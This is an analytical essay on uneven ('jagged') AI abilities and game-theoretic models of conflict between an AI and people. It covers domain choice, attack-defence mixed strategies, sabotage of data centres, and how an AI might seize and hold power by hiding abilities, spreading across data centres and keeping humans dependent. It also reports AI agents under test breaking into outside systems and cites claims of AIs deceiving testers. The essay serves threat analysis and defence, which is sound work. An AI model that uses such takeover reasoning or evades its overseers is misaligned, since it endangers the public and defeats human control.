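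## Who chooses where an uneven AI and its human opponents meet?

Human defenders are uneven because some take more care than others. A single AI system can also be uneven, far better than people at one task and far worse at another, which AI researchers call jaggedness. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gave the example of the best models of a year earlier, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The winner of a contest between people and such an AI could depend on the task, so it matters who picks it.

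### Measuring unevenness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, the AI's lead over people is its score minus people's average score, divided by the standard deviation of people's scores (a measure of how much they vary). This is called a z-score. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the method with two of the company's models. The z-scores are in brackets.

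| Task | People's average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |

Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index is the standard deviation of an AI's z-scores across tasks. With two tasks, it is half the distance between the two scores, so it falls from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the figures are offered only as an illustration. Morris and colleagues also cap each z-score, for example at 3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the index. For a contest, the cap removes useful information, because an AI with a lead of 3 looks the same as one with a lead of 30.

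Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, used far more data, taking 19,535 questions from existing tests. They had two language models rate how heavily each question draws on abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. They then used each AI's right and wrong answers to estimate its level in eight groups of abilities. Across the six AI systems they profiled, levels varied more between abilities than between model families. If that holds generally, a defensive AI may be weak in the same abilities as the hostile AI it is supposed to stop.

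Their method also has a setting for how abilities combine within a task, which ranges from averaging to the weakest-link rule. But no question was at the highest difficulty level and few were at the second highest, so the profiles are little help in judging how far an AI's best abilities extend.

An AI's performance can vary widely within a single field. OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, include scores of 100% and 42.4% on two tests of computer security, as listed by the software developer Simon Willison. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI's weak spots as local and opaque, since a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that one system can also give very different results when it repeats the same task. People who want to exploit a weak spot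 therefore have to find it and then check that the failure was not due to chance.

The AI may not detect its own weak spots either. Toner describes a Gemini model that tried to sell merchandise online and reported that the shop's "publish" button didn't work. The button worked, but the model couldn't click it properly.

### Do the gaps last?

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that AI progress looks faster to people who judge AI by its best performance than to people who judge it by its worst. Coey also thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps rising while the worst stays well below human level. Results from the two Gemini models suggest the opposite, but they cover only two tasks.

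Individual gaps can close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a player must explore, work out the rules and decide what the goal is. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the test's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Part of the gap came from the software used to run the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved a longstanding mathematics problem, so its poor score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did much better with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with similar software, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored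 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". People who rely on an AI's weakness could therefore lose that advantage overnight, without anyone training a new model.

ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence that AI is becoming even. Test designers look for tasks that AI does badly, and when AI closes one gap they look for another. A low score on a new test therefore shows that a gap exists, not that gaps are common.

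Toner gives several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for things like business strategy. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as whom to call when the official procedure fails. AI is also easier to use where nobody is trying to trick it, and it is less advanced in physical work than in work at a screen. The last two reasons matter most for a power grab. An AI's test scores usually come from settings without an opponent, so they may overstate its strength in a conflict, as they did for the Go programs.

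Toner doesn't conclude that uneven AI is harmless. Coey warns against waiting for AI's worst abilities to match people's, because by then its average and best abilities will be far beyond human level.

### One contest in four possible domains

Suppose an AI has the following leads over its human opponents. The numbers are invented, and a positive lead means the AI would win a contest in that domain.

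| Domain | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | +40 |
| Persuading people | +15 |
| Running factories | −20 |
| Holding a building against soldiers | −30 |

The AI leads by 40 if it chooses the domain and trails by 30 if people choose. If the domain is picked at random, the AI's average lead is (40 + 15 − 20 − 30)/4 = 1.25, although one side leads by at least 15 in each of the four domains.

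The choice of domain determines who wins only because the AI leads in some domains and trails in others. If it gained 35 points in every domain, it would win all four contests regardless of who chose. The jaggedness index would stay the same, because it measures how much the AI's scores vary across domains, not how high they are. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether people can still beat the AI in any domain.

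Often neither side can choose the domain freely, but each can rule some out. People might take critical systems offline, and an AI might avoid places that soldiers can reach. If people rule out the AI's best domain and the AI chooses from the rest, its lead drops from 40 to 15. If they rule out its best two, it trails by 20. If the two sides instead take turns ruling out a domain until only one is left, the side that goes first gets two of the three turns. The AI then trails by 20 if people start and leads by 15 if it starts.

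### When both sides choose

In many conflicts, each side has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Suppose an AI can attack either target A or target B, and people can guard only one of them. The table gives the AI's chance of success.

| | People guard A | People guard B |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks A | 50% | 90% |
| AI attacks B | 60% | 10% |

If people always guarded A, the AI would attack B and succeed 60% of the time. If the AI always attacked A, people would guard A and hold its success rate to 50%. Each side can do better by being unpredictable, so the solution is a pair of mixed strategies.

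Let p be the probability that the AI attacks A. Its percentage chance of success is 50p + 60(1 − p) if people guard A, and 90p + 10(1 − p) if they guard B. People will take whichever is lower, so the AI does best to make the two equal:

60 − 10p = 10 + 80p, so p = 5/9

Let q be the probability that people guard A. Attacking A then succeeds with a chance of 50q + 90(1 − q), and attacking B with a chance of 60q + 10(1 − q). People do best to make these equal:

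90 − 40q = 10 + 50q, so q = 8/9

With either probability, the AI's overall chance of success is 490/9, or about 54%.

People guard A 89% of the time, although only 56% of the attacks come there. They have to, because an unguarded A is such an easy target. If they guarded A only half the time, the AI would always attack it and succeed 70% of the time. The AI makes the other 44% of its attacks on B, where it is weaker, because B is usually unguarded.

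If the AI gets better at attacking B, it will attack B less often. Suppose its chance of success against an unguarded B rises from 60% to 80%. People then guard B 27% of the time instead of 11%, and the share of attacks on B falls from 44% to 36%. The AI's overall chance of success rises to 61%. So if an AI makes one kind of attack less often, that is poor evidence that it has become worse at that attack.

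People also gain from protecting B, the target where the AI is weaker. If better locks cut the AI's chance at an unguarded B from 60% to 50%, its overall chance falls from 54% to 50%. The same ten-point cut at an unguarded A would lower the overall chance by less than one point, because A is rarely unguarded.

### What decides who gets to choose

The AI's chance of success depends on who moves second. If the AI can see which target people are guarding, people do best to guard A, and the AI attacks B with a 60% chance of success. If people can see the attack coming in time to move their guard, the AI does best to attack A, with a 50% chance of success.

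An unreliable warning can protect people as well as a certain one, if they can act on it quickly enough. Suppose they normally guard A, but have a 20% chance of learning about an attack on B in time to move there. An attack on B then has a 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% chance of success, the same as an attack on A, so a certain warning would protect them no better. With a 10% chance of a warning, the AI succeeds about 52% of the time.

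Secrecy therefore favours the attacker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, argues that such an AI "will not offer a fair fight". In MIRI's *The Problem*, a superintelligence hides its abilities until it can strike decisively, and it may prepare many attacks at once, only one of which has to work. In the four-domain example, the AI would always get to compete in the domain where it leads by 40.

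MIRI describes an AI that substantially surpasses people in every respect. Such an AI would lead in all four domains and could win no matter who chose the domain. An uneven AI might be bad at hiding. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of skills, and says the first ones to try deceiving their testers are relatively bad at it. It warns that people may take these clumsy attempts as a sign that deception isn't a threat.

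Human defences are often easier to observe than an AI's plans, because laws are public and power stations cannot move. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) analyse a General Lotto contest of this kind, in which one side's budget is public and the other's is private. *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (2023) examines how resources that a side commits early interact with those it commits later. People have to build most of their defences early, so an AI can study them before it strikes. If people keep some forces uncommitted, such as emergency teams that can go wherever they are needed, they can also act later.

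Time also affects whether the chosen contest decides the outcome. Suppose an AI uses its skill with software, where it leads by 40, to take over a bank's computers. If the bank notices within an hour and disconnects them, the AI has to persuade somebody to reconnect them, where it leads by only 15, or send somebody to do it by force, where it trails by 30. But if the AI needs only ten minutes to achieve its goal, the later contests don't matter.

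A domain is also worth choosing only if winning there can stop the other side. An AI can beat every human at chess, but losing a game doesn't force anyone to give up control of a country. Soldiers can easily take a building from an AI that has no robots, but this achieves little if the AI is also running on computers in 50 other countries.

Some historical evidence suggests that weaker sides should avoid the contest their opponents want. Arreguín-Toft (2005) studied two centuries of wars between strong and weak opponents and found that the strong tended to win when both sides used a similar approach, while opposite approaches favoured the weak. Those wars were all between people, so they show that the choice of approach can matter but don't show which approach would work against an AI.

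### Adding battlefields

A side that dislikes the available contests can also create new ones. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, study a Colonel Blotto game in which both sides can add battlefields before they divide their troops. The weaker side adds battlefields if the difference in resources exceeds a threshold, but the stronger side never does. Extra battlefields spread the stronger side's troops more thinly, so the weaker side more often has the larger force on a given battlefield.

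Suppose one army has 4 units and the other has 1. On three battlefields, the stronger army can put more than 1 unit on each and win them all. On five it can't, so the weaker army has some chance of winning one. Once there are eight, the weaker army wins an eighth of them on average, and adding more doesn't raise its share. If the armies had 4 units and 3, the weaker one would already win three eighths on average with three battlefields, and adding more wouldn't raise that share. So new battlefields help the weaker army only when the difference in resources is large.

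*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) found that people play roughly this way when the larger force always wins a battlefield. Players with fewer resources left some battlefields empty at random, while players with more resources covered them all.

In these games, each battlefield counts separately. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) also considers a version in which only a side's worst battlefield counts. Adding battlefields then has a much larger effect. In the General Lotto game where one breach is enough, an attacker with a quarter of the defender's budget breaks through 12.5% of the time when there is one target and 60% when there are five. An AI much weaker than its human opponents would therefore have good reason to look for kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. If AI later became the stronger side, people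 would have the same reason to open new fronts against it.

### Striking at data centres

People might choose to attack the physical equipment that AI needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

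They describe a series of increasingly drastic actions a state might take against a rival's project. It might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the project's training data, perhaps through a blackmailed insider, then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power, and then bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it might turn to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hiding the computers underground would be expensive, could make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Any one rival could disable the project, so the project's security follows the weakest-link rule and the rivals' efforts follow the best-shot rule.

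The proposal concerns states that threaten other states' projects. An AI acting on its own might not respond to threats as a government would, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people may be unable to regain control once such a system escapes. A large training project also needs a huge, visible data centre, while an escaped AI might run on ordinary commercial servers that also run other people's software. Attacking those servers would do far more damage to the people who depend on them.

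Still, people's decisions now affect which contests they can choose later. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would endanger fewer people. MIRI wants governments to track the necessary hardware and restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut that work down if necessary. Both measures would help people move a conflict into the physical world, where an AI without robots is weak.

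### From taking power to holding it

An AI may need only one breach to get a foothold, but to keep power it has to protect everything it depends on, including electricity, cooling, computer networks, replacement chips and the people who maintain them. People are then the attackers, and one successful attack may be enough to remove the AI from power.

If the higher effort wins, an AI that has to hold ten essential supplies is in the same position as the earlier defender with ten targets. If it had the same resources as its human opponents, it would keep all ten only 5% of the time. It would need 50 times their resources for a 90% chance.

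A foothold might help the AI get them. *Conflict in the Shadow of Conflict* (Bang and Kim, 2016) studies conflicts in which the winner of one round has an advantage in the next. In their model, fiercer competition in one period goes with weaker competition in another. If an early foothold makes later rounds much easier, people should try hardest before the AI has one.

An AI can also reduce its dependence on any one supply by spreading across several data centres. Suppose each centre needs power, cooling and a network connection, and the AI survives as long as one centre has all three. This is a case of routes and stages, with each centre as a route. If the two sides have equal budgets, the AI's chances are as follows.

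| Number of data centres | Chance that the AI keeps at least one running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 12 | 88% |

These figures assume that the data centres share nothing. If all twelve used the same power grid, people could concentrate on the grid, and the AI's chance would be at most 50%.

An AI that takes power also has to keep it. If people have a 1% chance each month of overthrowing the AI, it has only a 30% chance of lasting ten years. If the monthly risk starts at 1% but halves every year as the AI strengthens its position, its chance of lasting ten years rises to 79%. People trying to win back control would then have their best chance in the early months.

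An AI's weak abilities matter more at this stage than in the first breach. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven AI may pose less risk of escaping human control because it needs people to do what it can't. Coey's model of teamwork shows how much that help could matter. Suppose holding power depends on four tasks, all of which must succeed.

| Who does the work | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Chance that all four succeed |
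|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 95% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| People | 50% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Whoever is better at each task | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

An AI that can keep people working on the last two tasks is far more secure than one that has to do everything itself. People might work for it because it paid or threatened them, or because they didn't know who was giving the orders. If they all stopped, its chance would fall from 69% to 5%. But refusing to work could do them great harm if hospitals and food supplies also depended on the AI. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable for this reason.

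None of this protects people from an AI whose only goal is to destroy, or from one that no longer needs anything people can attack. An AI with its own robots, factories and power supply would still have to defend them, but it would have far fewer weak domains where people could choose to confront it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that were being tested broke into the computer systems of outside organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the Hugging Face incident, Willison found Astra's high security scores unsurprising. The break-ins are evidence that AI agents can get through defences built for actual use, and that the barriers around a test can fail. They also happened in computer security, where current AI may be strongest relative to its opponents.

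They are much weaker evidence about a power grab. Entering a system is only one stage, and the agents did not have to keep control of an economy, replace the people who run it or withstand a long effort to remove the agents. A break-in during a test also does not show that an agent wanted power, since it may have been pursuing its assigned task in a way its developers did not intend.

We also can't use these incidents to estimate how often people would notice such an attack, because the record includes only break-ins that somebody discovered.
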